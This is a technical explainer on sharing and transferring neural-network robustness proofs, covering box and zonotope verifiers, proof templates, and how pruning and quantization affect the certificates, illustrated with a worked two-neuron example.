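# Proof sharing and proof transfer across pruned, quantized and approximate neural networks

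## Robustness proofs and what compression changes

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a given region, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Proof sharing reuses part of a finished proof for other regions on the same network, and proof transfer reuses it for a different network, usually a smaller or coarser copy of the first.

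Developers often train a network at full size and then compress it to fit the memory, power and speed limits of a phone or a car. The two usual methods are pruning, which deletes weights, and quantization, which stores them with fewer bits. But a verifier computes its proof from the exact weights of one network. If a developer verifies the original network and ships the compressed one, the proof doesn't cover the network that users run.

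### Networks, queries and verifiers

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers without loops. Each hidden layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and replaces every negative result with zero. That last step, the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), is the only nonlinear one. The final layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

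A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is small enough to verify by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(1.2·x1 + 0.9·x2)
- h2 = ReLU(1.1·x1 − 0.8·x2)
- o1 = h1 and o2 = 1.3·h2

At the input (0.5, 0.5) the hidden values are 1.05 and 0.15, the scores are 1.05 and 0.195, and the first class wins easily.

Local robustness means that a network gives the same label to every input in a given region around one input. The most common region, written {z : ‖x − z‖∞ ≤ ε} in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021), lets each coordinate of the input x move independently by at most ε. With ε = 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5), this gives the region I1, in which x1 and x2 both lie in [0.4, 0.6]. The property to prove on I1 is that o1 stays above o2, which means that the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, stays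 positive. A region and its property together form one query.

A single image can generate many queries. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) considers an attacker who can change the pixels in any one 2×2 patch of an image from MNIST, a standard set of 28×28-pixel handwritten digits. The patch can be in 729 positions, and the verifier must handle each one as a separate region. The paper also considers rotations, changes in brightness, and arbitrary changes to a fixed number of scattered pixels.

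If a sound verifier returns "true", the property holds on the whole region. A complete verifier also settles every query, returning "true" whenever the property holds and finding a counterexample otherwise. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", in which case the property may or may not hold. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Fischer and colleagues point out, so no known algorithm settles all queries in polynomial time. Most work on reusing proofs therefore starts from verifiers that are sound but incomplete.

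How much such a verifier can prove depends on the network and the size of the region. Fischer and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier trained for robustness, with five layers of 100 neurons and 94% accuracy on clean images. Its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, was 89.74% at ε = 0.1 and 81.40% at ε = 0.2.

The latest report on the field's yearly contest is Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which suggests how seriously the organisers take soundness. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates bounds through the network and splits a query into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. The organisers still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

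### Pushing a box through the network

Most incomplete verifiers use abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. The verifier encloses the input region in an abstract shape, a simple set described by a few numbers, because it cannot run the network on infinitely many inputs. It then computes, layer by layer, a new shape that contains every value the layer can take. If the property holds for the whole final shape, it holds for every input in the region, because that shape contains all of their outputs.

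The simplest abstract shape is a box, with one interval per neuron. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the verifier takes the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. For the highest value, it does the reverse. ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero.

On I1, the sum inside h1 ranges from 1.2·0.4 + 0.9·0.4 = 0.84 to 1.2·0.6 + 0.9·0.6 = 1.26. The sum inside h2 ranges from 1.1·0.4 − 0.8·0.6 = −0.04 to 1.1·0.6 − 0.8·0.4 = 0.34, and ReLU raises the lower bound to 0. So the hidden box is [0.84, 1.26] × [0, 0.34]. Since o2 is at most 1.3·0.34 = 0.442, the margin is at least 0.84 − 0.442 = 0.398. This is positive, so the calculation proves that the network is robust on I1.

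The bound is loose. The margin's true minimum is 0.638, at x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.4. The box proof combines the lowest h1, which requires x1 = 0.4, with the highest h2, which requires x1 = 0.6. No single input gives both, but a box doesn't track how neurons depend on one another. The proof still succeeds here, but in a network with more layers, or on a wider region, this imprecision can make the verifier return "unknown" for a true property.

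A zonotope is an abstract shape that represents each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each ranging over [−1, 1]. It therefore captures how neurons vary together and represents weighted sums exactly. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a zonotope verifier that also handles ReLU quickly and precisely. On an MNIST network of 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved 97% of its queries at ε = 0.1, taking 133 seconds per query on average.

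### Unstable neurons

In the example, the input to h1 on I1 lies in [0.84, 1.26]. It is never negative, so ReLU passes it through unchanged. The input to h2 lies in [−0.04, 0.34], and h2 is off for some inputs in the region and on for others. A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input interval includes both negative and positive values, and stable otherwise.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the standard account, in which a zonotope represents every stable neuron exactly and needs one extra noise symbol for every unstable one. A stable neuron is either the identity or the constant zero on the region in question, and both are linear. An unstable neuron's graph is flat up to zero and rises afterwards, so no single linear formula matches it and the verifier has to cover it with a larger shape. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*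 (2021) describes the usual solution as shearing a box into a parallelogram that fits the graph more closely.

DeepZ chooses the parallelogram of smallest area. For an unstable neuron with input v in [l, u] it replaces ReLU(v) with

λ·v + μ + μ·e, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)),

and e is a new noise symbol between −1 and 1. For h2, with l = −0.04 and u = 0.34, the slope λ is about 0.895 and μ about 0.018. The parallelogram is thus about 0.036 tall at every point, and it admits values slightly below zero, which ReLU never outputs. On I1 this slack happens to cost nothing: a zonotope calculation of o1 − o2 gives the true minimum of 0.638, because the upper edge of the parallelogram touches the graph at exactly the input where the margin is smallest. That is luck, and a deep network does not have it at every neuron. The next layer treats the impossible values as real ones and multiplies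 them by its own weights. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call ReLU layers the primary source of imprecision for this reason, and note that the loss compounds from layer to layer until the final bounds may be too loose to settle anything.

Widening the region makes more neurons unstable. Singh and colleagues saw DeepZ's running time rise with ε, since every unstable neuron adds a noise symbol that DeepZ must carry through the rest of the network. Unstable neurons also add work for complete verifiers, which can split each one into an "on" case and an "off" case, both linear, and prove the property in each. With n unstable neurons, there can be 2ⁿ cases.

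Compression can change whether a neuron is unstable, because the neuron's input interval depends on its weights. The interval for h2 has a lower end of only −0.04, so a small change in either of its two weights can move the whole interval to one side of zero or widen it. Either change affects how much precision the verifier loses at h2.

### Pruning and quantization

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values because they are assumed to contribute least. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) counts it among the simplest and most effective ways to choose what to remove. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Tran and colleagues set the pattern for many later methods by training a network, deleting every connection whose weight fell below a threshold, and retraining what was left. They cut the image classifier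 AlexNet from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy.

Han and colleagues found that with retraining they could prune AlexNet to about a tenth of its connections before its accuracy began to fall, compared with about a third without retraining. But retraining changes the surviving weights, so a pruned network may share almost no exact weights with its original. Pruning can also remove whole neurons, which changes the shape of the layers.

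Quantization keeps the weights but restricts them to a grid. In the scheme that Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) set out in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, the device stores an integer q in place of each real number r, and the two are related by

r = s(q − z).

The scale s is a positive real number equal to the distance between neighbouring grid points. The zero point z is the integer that represents the real number 0. Jacob and colleagues require 0 to be exactly representable because networks often pad the edges of their arrays with zeros. With 8 bits, q has 256 possible values.

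With s = 0.25 and z = 0, the weight 1.2 is 4.8 grid steps from zero, so the device stores q = 5 and computes with 1.25. The weight −0.8 is stored as q = −3 and becomes −0.75. Rounding to the nearest grid point moves a weight by at most s/2 if the weight lies within the grid's range.

Applying these methods to the example gives three compressed networks. Quantization produces the first two by rounding all weights to multiples of s = 0.25 and s = 0.5, respectively. Pruning produces the third by removing the first-layer weight with the smallest magnitude, −0.8, without retraining. All three networks keep o1 = h1.

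| Network | h1 | h2 | o2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ReLU(1.2·x1 + 0.9·x2) | ReLU(1.1·x1 − 0.8·x2) | 1.3·h2 |
| Rounded to quarters | ReLU(1.25·x1 + 1.0·x2) | ReLU(1.0·x1 − 0.75·x2) | 1.25·h2 |
| Rounded to halves | ReLU(1.0·x1 + 1.0·x2) | ReLU(1.0·x1 − 1.0·x2) | 1.5·h2 |
| Pruned | ReLU(1.2·x1 + 0.9·x2) | ReLU(1.1·x1) | 1.3·h2 |

Both grids are far coarser than any in ordinary use. An 8-bit grid from −0.8 to 1.3 would have steps of about 0.008. But real networks have millions of weights, and their small rounding errors can add up over many layers. The example also rounds only the weights, whereas Jacob and colleagues' scheme converts the values passed between layers to 8-bit integers too, so the device rounds again while it computes.

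### Why the old proof does not carry over

Written out in full, the proof for the original network on I1 needs three lines:

1. h1 ≥ 1.2·0.4 + 0.9·0.4 = 0.84
2. h2 ≤ 1.1·0.6 − 0.8·0.4 = 0.34
3. o1 − o2 ≥ 0.84 − 1.3·0.34 = 0.398

The 0.4 and 0.6 in the proof come from the region, and everything else comes from the network's five weights: 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, −0.8 and 1.3. The network whose weights are multiples of 0.25 shares none of these, so no line of the proof applies to it. Its hidden values may well stay within the same bounds, but that needs a separate check.

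Line 2 of the proof is false for the pruned network. At x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.4, the network's second hidden neuron outputs 1.1·0.6 = 0.66, almost double the limit in line 2. Line 3 depends on line 2, so the proof no longer establishes the guarantee of 0.398. The pruned network still labels this input correctly, with scores o1 = 1.08 and o2 = 0.858, so the property holds here even though the proof fails. This one input doesn't show whether the property holds on the rest of I1, which is why the developer wanted a proof.

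In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed that quantization can make a robust network vulnerable or a vulnerable one robust. A network may also be robust at one number of bits and vulnerable at a higher number, so a developer cannot verify the coarsest version and assume that the finer ones are safe.

Test accuracy cannot replace a robustness proof because it is an average over sampled inputs. Like earlier work, Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *SimCert* that such averages miss the particular inputs on which a compressed network gets much worse.

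The obvious remedy is to run the verifier again on the compressed network, which is sensible for one small network. But developers usually try several compressed versions before choosing one. As Ugare, Singh and Misailovic point out, almost all verifiers have to start from scratch after even a slight change to the network. With the 2×2 patches described earlier, verifying three compressed networks on 100 images takes 218,700 queries.

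Researchers have proposed several ways around this problem. Fischer and colleagues store a proved region from an intermediate layer, called a template, and stop verifying a new query as soon as its abstract shape fits inside. Ugare and colleagues adjust such templates to the compressed network and check that they still imply the property there. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, keep the small sets of contradictory constraints that ruled out counterexamples in the original network, and test whether each set is still contradictory after compression. Other methods, including *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), bound the difference between the two networks at every layer. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves that the margin can change by at most twice the largest change in any score, so a large enough margin in one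 network guarantees the property in the other. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, work with certificates that hold with high probability, and estimate by sampling how often the compressed network disagrees with the original. Researchers can also drop the old proof and certify the compressed network directly, in its own integer arithmetic if necessary, but *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that this problem is PSPACE-hard when the specification is written in terms of individual bits.

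## Storing a proof as a template and reusing it for new inputs

An ordinary verifier pushes each of the 729 patch queries for one MNIST image through the whole network. Fischer and colleagues noticed that, partway through, the abstract shape for one query often lies inside the shape for another. If the verifier has already completed the proof for the larger shape, it can stop there. Their method keeps the network the same and changes only the input region.

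### When one proof covers another

Split a network of L layers at some layer k. Layers 1 to k form the prefix, and the layers after k form the suffix. Write Sₖ(I) for the abstract shape that the verifier computes at layer k when it starts from the input region I. In the terms of Fischer and colleagues, the proof for region I subsumes the proof for region J if, at some layer k,

Sₖ(J) ⊆ Sₖ(I).

Suppose the verifier has proved the property for I by pushing Sₖ(I) through the suffix. If Sₖ(I) contains Sₖ(J), the property also holds for J, because every value that an input in J can produce at layer k lies in Sₖ(J). Reusing the proof is only useful when J lies at least partly outside I, since the proof for I already covers any region inside it.

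Patches are a good test of the idea because a patch region never lies inside an ε region at the input unless ε is 1. A patch can turn a black pixel white, while an ε region lets each pixel change by at most ε. Fischer and colleagues took the five-layer MNIST classifier described earlier and randomly picked 1,000 images whose ε region a box verifier could prove. For each image, they sampled two positions of a 2×2 patch and compared the shapes layer by layer. The table gives the share of patch regions whose shape lay inside that of the ε region.

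| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 61.40% | 72.85% | 77.65% | 81.75% | 82.70% |
| ε = 0.2 | 62.85% | 77.05% | 82.40% | 86.05% | 86.60% |

None of the patch regions fit at the input, but more than 60% fit after a single layer. The sample was favourable, though, because it excluded every image on which the ε proof had failed.

Fischer and colleagues conjecture two causes. The first is imprecision. Shapes become looser with every layer, and a looser shape is more likely to contain another, especially if it started from a large ε. This helps reuse, but the same looseness eventually stops a verifier from proving anything. The second is that as a classifier turns pixels into more general features, the activations of similar images move closer together. The researchers suspect that the same happens to whole regions of images.

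Another, simpler explanation for the high rate at layer 1 is that a 2×2 patch changes only four pixels, while the region with ε = 0.1 lets all 784 change. If a neuron reads every pixel with weights of equal size w, the patch can shift its sum by at most 4w, since each pixel changes by at most 1. The region can shift the sum by 0.1 · 784 · w = 78.4w in either direction, so the patch's interval fits easily inside the region's. Real weights are uneven, though, and containment fails if the patch's interval extends beyond the region's for even one of the 100 neurons.

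### From a proof to a template

The shape left over from a proof is usually smaller than it could be. In the two-neuron example, the hidden box for I1 is [0.84, 1.26] × [0, 0.34] and guarantees a margin of 0.398. Any positive margin would do, so there is room to widen the box. Take

T = [0.7, 1.5] × [0, 0.5].

If the hidden values lie in T, then o1 is at least 0.7 and o2 is at most 1.3·0.5 = 0.65, so o1 exceeds o2 by at least 0.05. T is therefore a valid template, meaning that the verifier can prove the property from T through the suffix.

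Now take a new region I2, in which x1 lies in [0.5, 0.6] and x2 in [0.3, 0.7]. It isn't inside I1, where x2 stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The verifier runs the prefix:

- h1 ranges from 1.2·0.5 + 0.9·0.3 = 0.87 to 1.2·0.6 + 0.9·0.7 = 1.35.
- The sum inside h2 ranges from 1.1·0.5 − 0.8·0.7 = −0.01 to 1.1·0.6 − 0.8·0.3 = 0.42, and ReLU raises the lower end to 0.

The hidden box [0.87, 1.35] × [0, 0.42] lies inside T, so the verifier finishes the proof for I2 without running the suffix. The unwidened box from I1 would not have contained this hidden box, since 1.35 > 1.26 and 0.42 > 0.34.

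The hard part is choosing templates that catch many queries. Fischer and colleagues state it as an optimisation problem, called template generation. Given an image, a layer k and the queries I1, …, Ir, find a set of at most m templates that maximises the number of queries i for which

Sₖ(Ii) ⊆ T for at least one T in the set,

subject to the condition that every T in the set is valid. A wide template catches more queries but is harder to prove, which is why the problem allows several templates instead of one. Checking validity exactly is as hard as any other exact verification, so the authors settle for an approximate solution. The companion problem, template matching, is to decide whether the shape of a new query lies inside any stored template. More templates, or more intricate ones, catch more queries but take longer to build and to compare.

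### The algorithm and its soundness

The full procedure for one image has four steps:

1. Generate the templates at layer k and prove that each is valid.
2. For each query, push the input region through the prefix to get its shape S at layer k.
3. Compare S with the templates one at a time. If S lies inside one of them, return "true" and go on to the next query.
4. If S lies inside none, push S through the suffix and check the property in the usual way.

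The procedure can return "true" only at steps 3 and 4, and it is sound in both cases. If it returns "true" at step 3, S lies inside a valid template T. The verifier that computed S is sound, so S contains every value that the region can produce at layer k. All those values therefore lie in T, and the property holds for everything in T. If it returns "true" at step 4, the verifier has proved the query from start to finish, so the property holds because the verifier is sound.

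The argument holds regardless of where a template came from, provided that the verifier has proved the template valid. A bad guess wastes time, but it cannot make the verifier accept a false statement. The proof of validity depends on the suffix, so the verifier must check a template again after compression.

A query that matches no template may still have the property. With x1 in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 in [0.6, 0.9], the hidden box is [1.02, 1.53] × [0, 0.18]. This box is not contained in T because 1.53 exceeds 1.5, but its margin is at least 1.02 − 1.3·0.18 = 0.786, well above the 0.05 that T guarantees. Because step 4 handles such cases, the procedure proves every query that the verifier could prove alone, as long as the verifier computes each layer's shape only from the shapes before it. Fischer and colleagues note that a slower, more precise verifier could check the templates, so that a match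 might settle queries on which the usual verifier would return "unknown". They focused on speed and left this for future work.

### Why the templates are boxes

A verifier can prove more with zonotopes than with boxes, but zonotopes can make the containment test in step 3 too slow. Testing whether one shape lies inside a general zonotope can require enumerating the zonotope's faces or corners, and there are too many of these in a layer with hundreds of neurons. The restricted polyhedra used by the verifier DeepPoly, another common family of shapes, require a linear program for each test, which Fischer and colleagues judged too slow in practice.

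Checking whether a query region fits inside a box template is easy, whatever the region's shape. If a zonotope gives neuron i the value aᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·eⱼ, with noise symbols eⱼ, that value differs from its centre aᵢ by at most Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ|. The centres and these maximum distances define the smallest box around the zonotope. The verifier compares the lower and upper bounds of that box with those of the template, which takes two comparisons per neuron, or 400 for a layer of 200 neurons.

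The method represents queries as DeepZ zonotopes and templates as boxes. If a query fails to match a template, the verifier continues with the original zonotope rather than the box around it, so no precision is lost before step 4.

### Making and widening a template

To make a template for patch queries, Fischer and colleagues start from the largest ε region around the image that the verifier can prove. They had found that such regions capture most patches at intermediate layers. The procedure then runs two searches.

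A binary search finds the largest ε at which DeepZ still proves the region. The verifier then draws the smallest box around the resulting zonotope at layer k. This box is often invalid because it includes combinations of neuron values that the zonotope excluded. On I1, drawing the box lowers the provable margin from 0.638 to 0.398, and the margin can turn negative on a region already close to the limit. A second binary search therefore finds the largest factor β by which the verifier can scale the box about its centre and still prove the property through the suffix. This shrinks an invalid box (β < 1) or widens a box with spare margin (β > 1).

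Both searches are approximate. DeepZ can fail to verify a region but succeed on a larger one that contains it, so a binary search may stop below the maximum. The resulting template is still valid, but somewhat smaller than it could have been.

If the verifier uses boxes throughout, the two-neuron network's provable margin around (0.5, 0.5) is 0.855 − 4.57ε, which stays positive up to about ε = 0.187. At that value, the hidden box is roughly [0.66, 1.44] × [0, 0.51], close to the hand-picked T. The input region, which is the largest ε region this verifier can prove, runs from 0.313 to 0.687 in each coordinate, so it doesn't contain I2, whose x2 reaches 0.3 and 0.7. The hidden box does, however, cover I2's image at the hidden layer.

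A single image can have several templates. The method divides the pixels into groups, such as the four quarters of the image, and makes one template per group by letting only those pixels vary. It can also store templates at several layers. The search for ε runs once, and only the boxing and scaling repeat for each layer. The verifier checks a query's shape against the template at the earliest layer first. If the shape doesn't fit, the verifier propagates it to the next layer that has a template.

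### Patch experiments

Fischer and colleagues tested the method on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour images. For each dataset, they trained one network with seven layers of 200 neurons and one with nine layers of 500. They used DeepZ both as the baseline and as the verifier inside their own method. All reported times include the time taken to create the templates.

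They first varied the layer, using one template per image. The table below gives the results for the seven-layer MNIST network. Its last column assumes that every query fits the template.

| Template layer | Containment rate | Measured speedup | Speedup if every query fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 1.08× | 3.75× |
| 2 | 85.6% | 1.83× | 2.51× |
| 3 | 94.1% | 1.72× | 1.92× |
| 4 | 95.2% | 1.49× | 1.56× |

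A match at layer 1 would save most of the verification work, but few queries match there. Nearly all queries match at layer 4, but by then much less of the network is left to skip. The measured speedups at layers 3 and 4 are already close to the maximum possible, so better templates would gain little there. Larger gains may be possible at layers 1 and 2, but they would require templates that match more queries.

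Adding templates raised the containment rate slightly but greatly increased the running time. With templates at layers 2 and 3, one template covering the whole image contained 94.1% of patches and took 1.11 seconds per image. Four templates, one for each quarter, contained 95.0% but took 3.49 seconds, longer than the 2.14 seconds DeepZ took without templates. The main comparison therefore used one template at each of layers 2 and 3.

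| Dataset and network | Patches proved | Patches contained in a template | Seconds per image, DeepZ alone | Seconds per image, with templates | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7×200 | 97.0% | 94.1% | 2.10 | 1.10 | 1.9× |
| MNIST, 9×500 | 95.3% | 93.0% | 2.70 | 1.32 | 2.0× |
| CIFAR-10, 7×200 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 3.28 | 2.45 | 1.3× |
| CIFAR-10, 9×500 | 46.2% | 34.2% | 5.48 | 4.48 | 1.2× |

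The weak CIFAR-10 results stem more from the networks than from the templates. Both networks classify fewer than half of the clean images correctly, and DeepZ cannot prove most of their patch queries. A query on which the property fails cannot fit inside a valid template. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, templates caught about four fifths of the queries that DeepZ could prove. For the rest, the verifier made the comparison and then still had to run the suffix. The chosen layers were also not ideal for that network, since a template at layer 3 alone was faster, at 2.32 seconds. With 3×3 patches, the speedups were about 1.6× on MNIST and 1.3× on CIFAR-10.

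All four networks were trained with interval training against patches, which optimises them to be easy to prove robust with boxes. The results may not generalise, because Das and colleagues later found that containment rates vary widely with training method, dataset and layer, and that fixed templates at layers 2 and 3 sometimes slow verification.

### Rotations and changes of brightness

Reusing templates gives larger savings for geometric changes such as rotation. The set of images a rotation can produce is curved, so a verifier has to enclose it in a simpler region. For a wide range of angles, that region is too loose to prove anything, so the usual approach splits the range into many small pieces and proves each separately. Finer splitting proves more images but multiplies the number of queries, and neighbouring pieces produce similar queries.

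Fischer and colleagues tested the seven-layer network on 100 MNIST images, combining rotations of up to 2° with contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%. With a split setting of 4, DeepZ verified 73% of the images, and a single template cut the time per image from 3.06 to 1.87 seconds, a speedup of 1.6×. With a setting of 10, it verified 95%, and the template cut the time from 38.50 to 13.38 seconds, a speedup of 2.9×. The finer split raised the share of pieces that fit the template from 73.1% to 94.9%. It also produced more pieces, which spread out the time spent making the template.

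Rotations of up to 40°, split into 200 pieces, were harder because an image turned by 40° looks quite different from the upright one. A single template around the upright image covered only 38.0% of the pieces. With the range divided into three equal parts and one template made around the image rotated to the middle of each, the templates covered 58.5%. This took 8.34 seconds per image, compared with 9.15 for one template and 11.79 for DeepZ alone. Unlike with patches, the extra templates saved more time than they took to create. The guarantee remained weak, because an image counts as robust only if all 200 of its pieces are proved. DeepZ could prove 82.1% of the pieces, but all 200 for just 15% of images.

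### Other images and other architectures

Each template in these experiments serves only one image, and the verifier makes new templates for the next. Fischer and colleagues also observed containment between regions around different images, so they propose choosing templates that cover as many queries as possible from a whole distribution of inputs instead of from one image's list. A developer could then build the templates once, before any query arrives. Each template would still prove only one label, so an image of a 3 could use only templates for the label 3.

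Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, are less suited to the method. For a query's box to fit inside a template, the template must have some width at every neuron where the query has width. In a fully connected layer, every neuron is connected to every input, so changing any group of pixels affects the whole layer. A neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small neighbourhood. If a template comes from changes to one part of the image, neurons connected only to other parts have no width in it, and the box for a patch placed there cannot fit.

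Letting all the pixels vary gives every neuron some width, but possibly not enough to cover the effect of a patch. With equal weights w, a neuron that reads a 3×3 window can shift by 0.1 · 9 · w = 0.9w under ε = 0.1, whereas a 2×2 patch inside the window can shift it by up to 4w. The ratio of template to patch is therefore 0.9 to 4, compared with 78.4 to 4 in the fully connected layer. Fischer and colleagues expect matches in convolutional networks only at later layers, which combine information from larger parts of the image, and by then the verifier has less of the network left to skip. They expect the same problem in recurrent networks, which read their input a piece at a time, and suggest that other ways of making templates might get around it.

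## Carrying templates over to a pruned or quantized network

Compression can spoil a template in two ways. The new suffix may give the wrong label for some points in the template, and the new prefix may move a query's shape to a different part of layer k. Ugare and colleagues built a tool, FANC, that deals with both problems. For each image it works as follows:

1. Make a set of templates at layer k of the original network.
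2. For each compressed network, run the unchanged image through the first k layers and use the result to widen the templates.
3. Push each widened template through the compressed network's suffix, and discard it if the verifier cannot prove the property from it.
4. Verify each query on the compressed network as before: stop at layer k if its shape lies inside a surviving template, and otherwise go on through the suffix.

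Step 1 happens once per image, and the other steps repeat for every compressed network. FANC counts an image as verified only if all its regions pass, so it stops at the first region it cannot prove. It then returns "unknown" for that image, because neither the templates nor the underlying verifier searches for counterexamples.

### Validity and containment

Write N′ for the compressed network and S′ₖ(I) for the abstract shape that the verifier computes at layer k of N′ from the input region I. A template T covers the query on N′ if two conditions hold:

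- **Validity:** the verifier can prove the property from T through the suffix of N′.
- **Containment:** S′ₖ(I) ⊆ T.

The soundness proof is the earlier one with N′ in place of the original network. By containment, N′ maps every input in I to a point in T at layer k. By validity, the suffix of N′ maps every point in T to an output that satisfies the property, so the property holds for every input in I.

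This argument does not use the original network. The term "proof transfer" therefore slightly overstates what happens, because only a candidate region moves from the original network to the compressed one, where the verifier has to prove it valid again. The saving comes from sharing that new proof. On a fully connected MNIST network, FANC makes 16 templates per image, so 16 runs through the suffix can replace as many as 729.

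The verifier can therefore also run different queries on the compressed network from those it proved on the original. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, a monograph co-written by all three FANC authors, mention a developer who repairs a network after its inputs have shifted and then needs to verify it on different queries. The old templates are still sound in that case, but they may match fewer of the new queries.

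Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, had already proposed similar checks for networks that change slightly through further training. They keep the shape from every layer of the original proof. The old proof carries over if the new first layer maps all the inputs into the first shape, each later layer maps its stored shape into the next one, and the last layer produces only safe outputs. Each check involves a single layer, so the checks can run in parallel and use exact methods that would be too slow for the whole network. A developer can also keep only some of the shapes and check several layers at a time. With a single stored shape, their conditions are exactly validity and containment.

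Unlike templates that the verifier has widened in advance, Cheng and Yan's stored shapes have no deliberate slack. In the two-neuron example, the original proof for I1 gives the hidden box [0.84, 1.26] × [0, 0.34]. On the network rounded to quarters, h1 reaches 1.25·0.6 + 0.6 = 1.35 at the corner x1 = x2 = 0.6, which is outside the stored box. An exact method would find the same value. A widened template can still contain it.

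### Matches that the verifier could not prove alone

If a verifier can prove the property from T, it can also prove it from any smaller shape inside T, provided its analyzer is monotonic, meaning that a smaller input region always produces a smaller or identical output shape. Box analysis is monotonic, but DeepZ isn't, because the slope u/(u − l) of its parallelogram for an unstable neuron changes with the interval [l, u].

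The claim that ReLU(v) ≥ v/2 is true for every number v, but DeepZ can prove it on the interval [−1, 1] and not on the smaller interval [−0.5, 1]. On [−1, 1], the slope is 1/2 and the lower edge of the parallelogram is the line v/2, which proves the claim. On [−0.5, 1], the slope is 2/3 and the lower edge is the line 2v/3. At v = −0.5 this edge is at −0.333, below the required −0.25.

Suppose that [−1, 1] is a template and [−0.5, 1] is the shape of a query. The query is safe even though DeepZ would return "unknown" for it, because the proof for the template established the claim for every v between −1 and 1, which includes every v between −0.5 and 1.

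Matching can therefore occasionally prove a query that the verifier would miss, and the fallback in step 4 ensures that FANC still proves every query the verifier can. Ugare and colleagues state this guarantee as a theorem that FANC is at least as precise as the verifier it is built on.

### Three compressed networks, three outcomes

The compressed versions of the two-neuron network show that one of the two conditions can hold while the other fails. The template is still T = [0.7, 1.5] × [0, 0.5], the query is I1, and the verifier uses boxes. FANC would widen T first, but this example leaves T unchanged.

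| Network | Lowest margin computed from T | Hidden box for I1 | Inside T? | Lowest margin computed from I1 directly | True minimum margin on I1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | [0.84, 1.26] × [0, 0.34] | yes | 0.398 | 0.638 |
| Rounded to quarters | 0.075 | [0.90, 1.35] × [0, 0.30] | yes | 0.525 | 0.775 |
| Rounded to halves | −0.05 | [0.80, 1.20] × [0, 0.20] | yes | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Pruned | 0.05 | [0.84, 1.26] × [0.44, 0.66] | no | −0.018 | 0.222 |

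Rounding to quarters changes the last weight from 1.3 to 1.25. The lowest margin on T is now 0.7 − 1.25·0.5 = 0.075, slightly higher than on the original network. The verifier accepts the template, finds that I1's hidden box lies inside it, and stops.

Rounding to halves raises the same weight to 1.5. At the corner of T where h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0.5, the scores are o1 = 0.7 and o2 = 0.75, so the template is invalid and FANC would discard it. The input x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.1 produces exactly these hidden values and the network mislabels it, so the failure is not due to imprecision. But this input lies well outside I1, and the hidden box for I1 stays far from that corner. Ordinary verification proves the query with a margin of at least 0.5.

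Pruning does not change the suffix, so T remains valid. But it removes the term −0.8·x2 from the prefix, and h2 then ranges from 0.44 to 0.66 on I1, partly above the template's limit of 0.5. The verifier must therefore continue to the output, where box analysis gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.84 − 1.3·0.66 = −0.018. Because this bound is negative, the verifier returns "unknown", although the property holds with a true minimum margin of 0.222.

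No box template could have covered this last query. I1's hidden box includes the point (0.84, 0.66), where o2 = 0.858 is larger than o1. No input in I1 produces that point, but any box that contains I1's box must include it and is therefore invalid. A zonotope can exclude the point. Both hidden neurons of the pruned network are stable on I1, so DeepZ represents them exactly and computes the true margin of 0.222. FANC with DeepZ would therefore prove the query, but only by running the suffix, so the template would save no computation.

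The compressed network is therefore robust on I1 in both failed transfers. If a template is invalid or a query falls outside it, the developer still has to verify the query, because neither failure shows whether the network is robust.

### Making templates from patches of the image

Ideally, a template would be maximal, meaning that no larger valid template contains it. Ugare and colleagues consider that finding one takes too much computation, even with boxes, so FANC looks for reasonably large templates instead. Like Fischer and colleagues' method, it starts from the largest ε region that the verifier can prove on the original network, and stores a box around that region's shape at layer k. It does this once for each square patch of κ × κ pixels, letting only the pixels in the patch vary.

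Fischer and colleagues use a single template for the whole image, which is the special case where κ equals the image's width. FANC uses several templates because some may be invalid on the compressed network while others can still be useful. For the fully connected MNIST network, κ is 7, which divides the 28×28 image into 16 patches. FANC uses four patches for a convolutional MNIST network and for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network.

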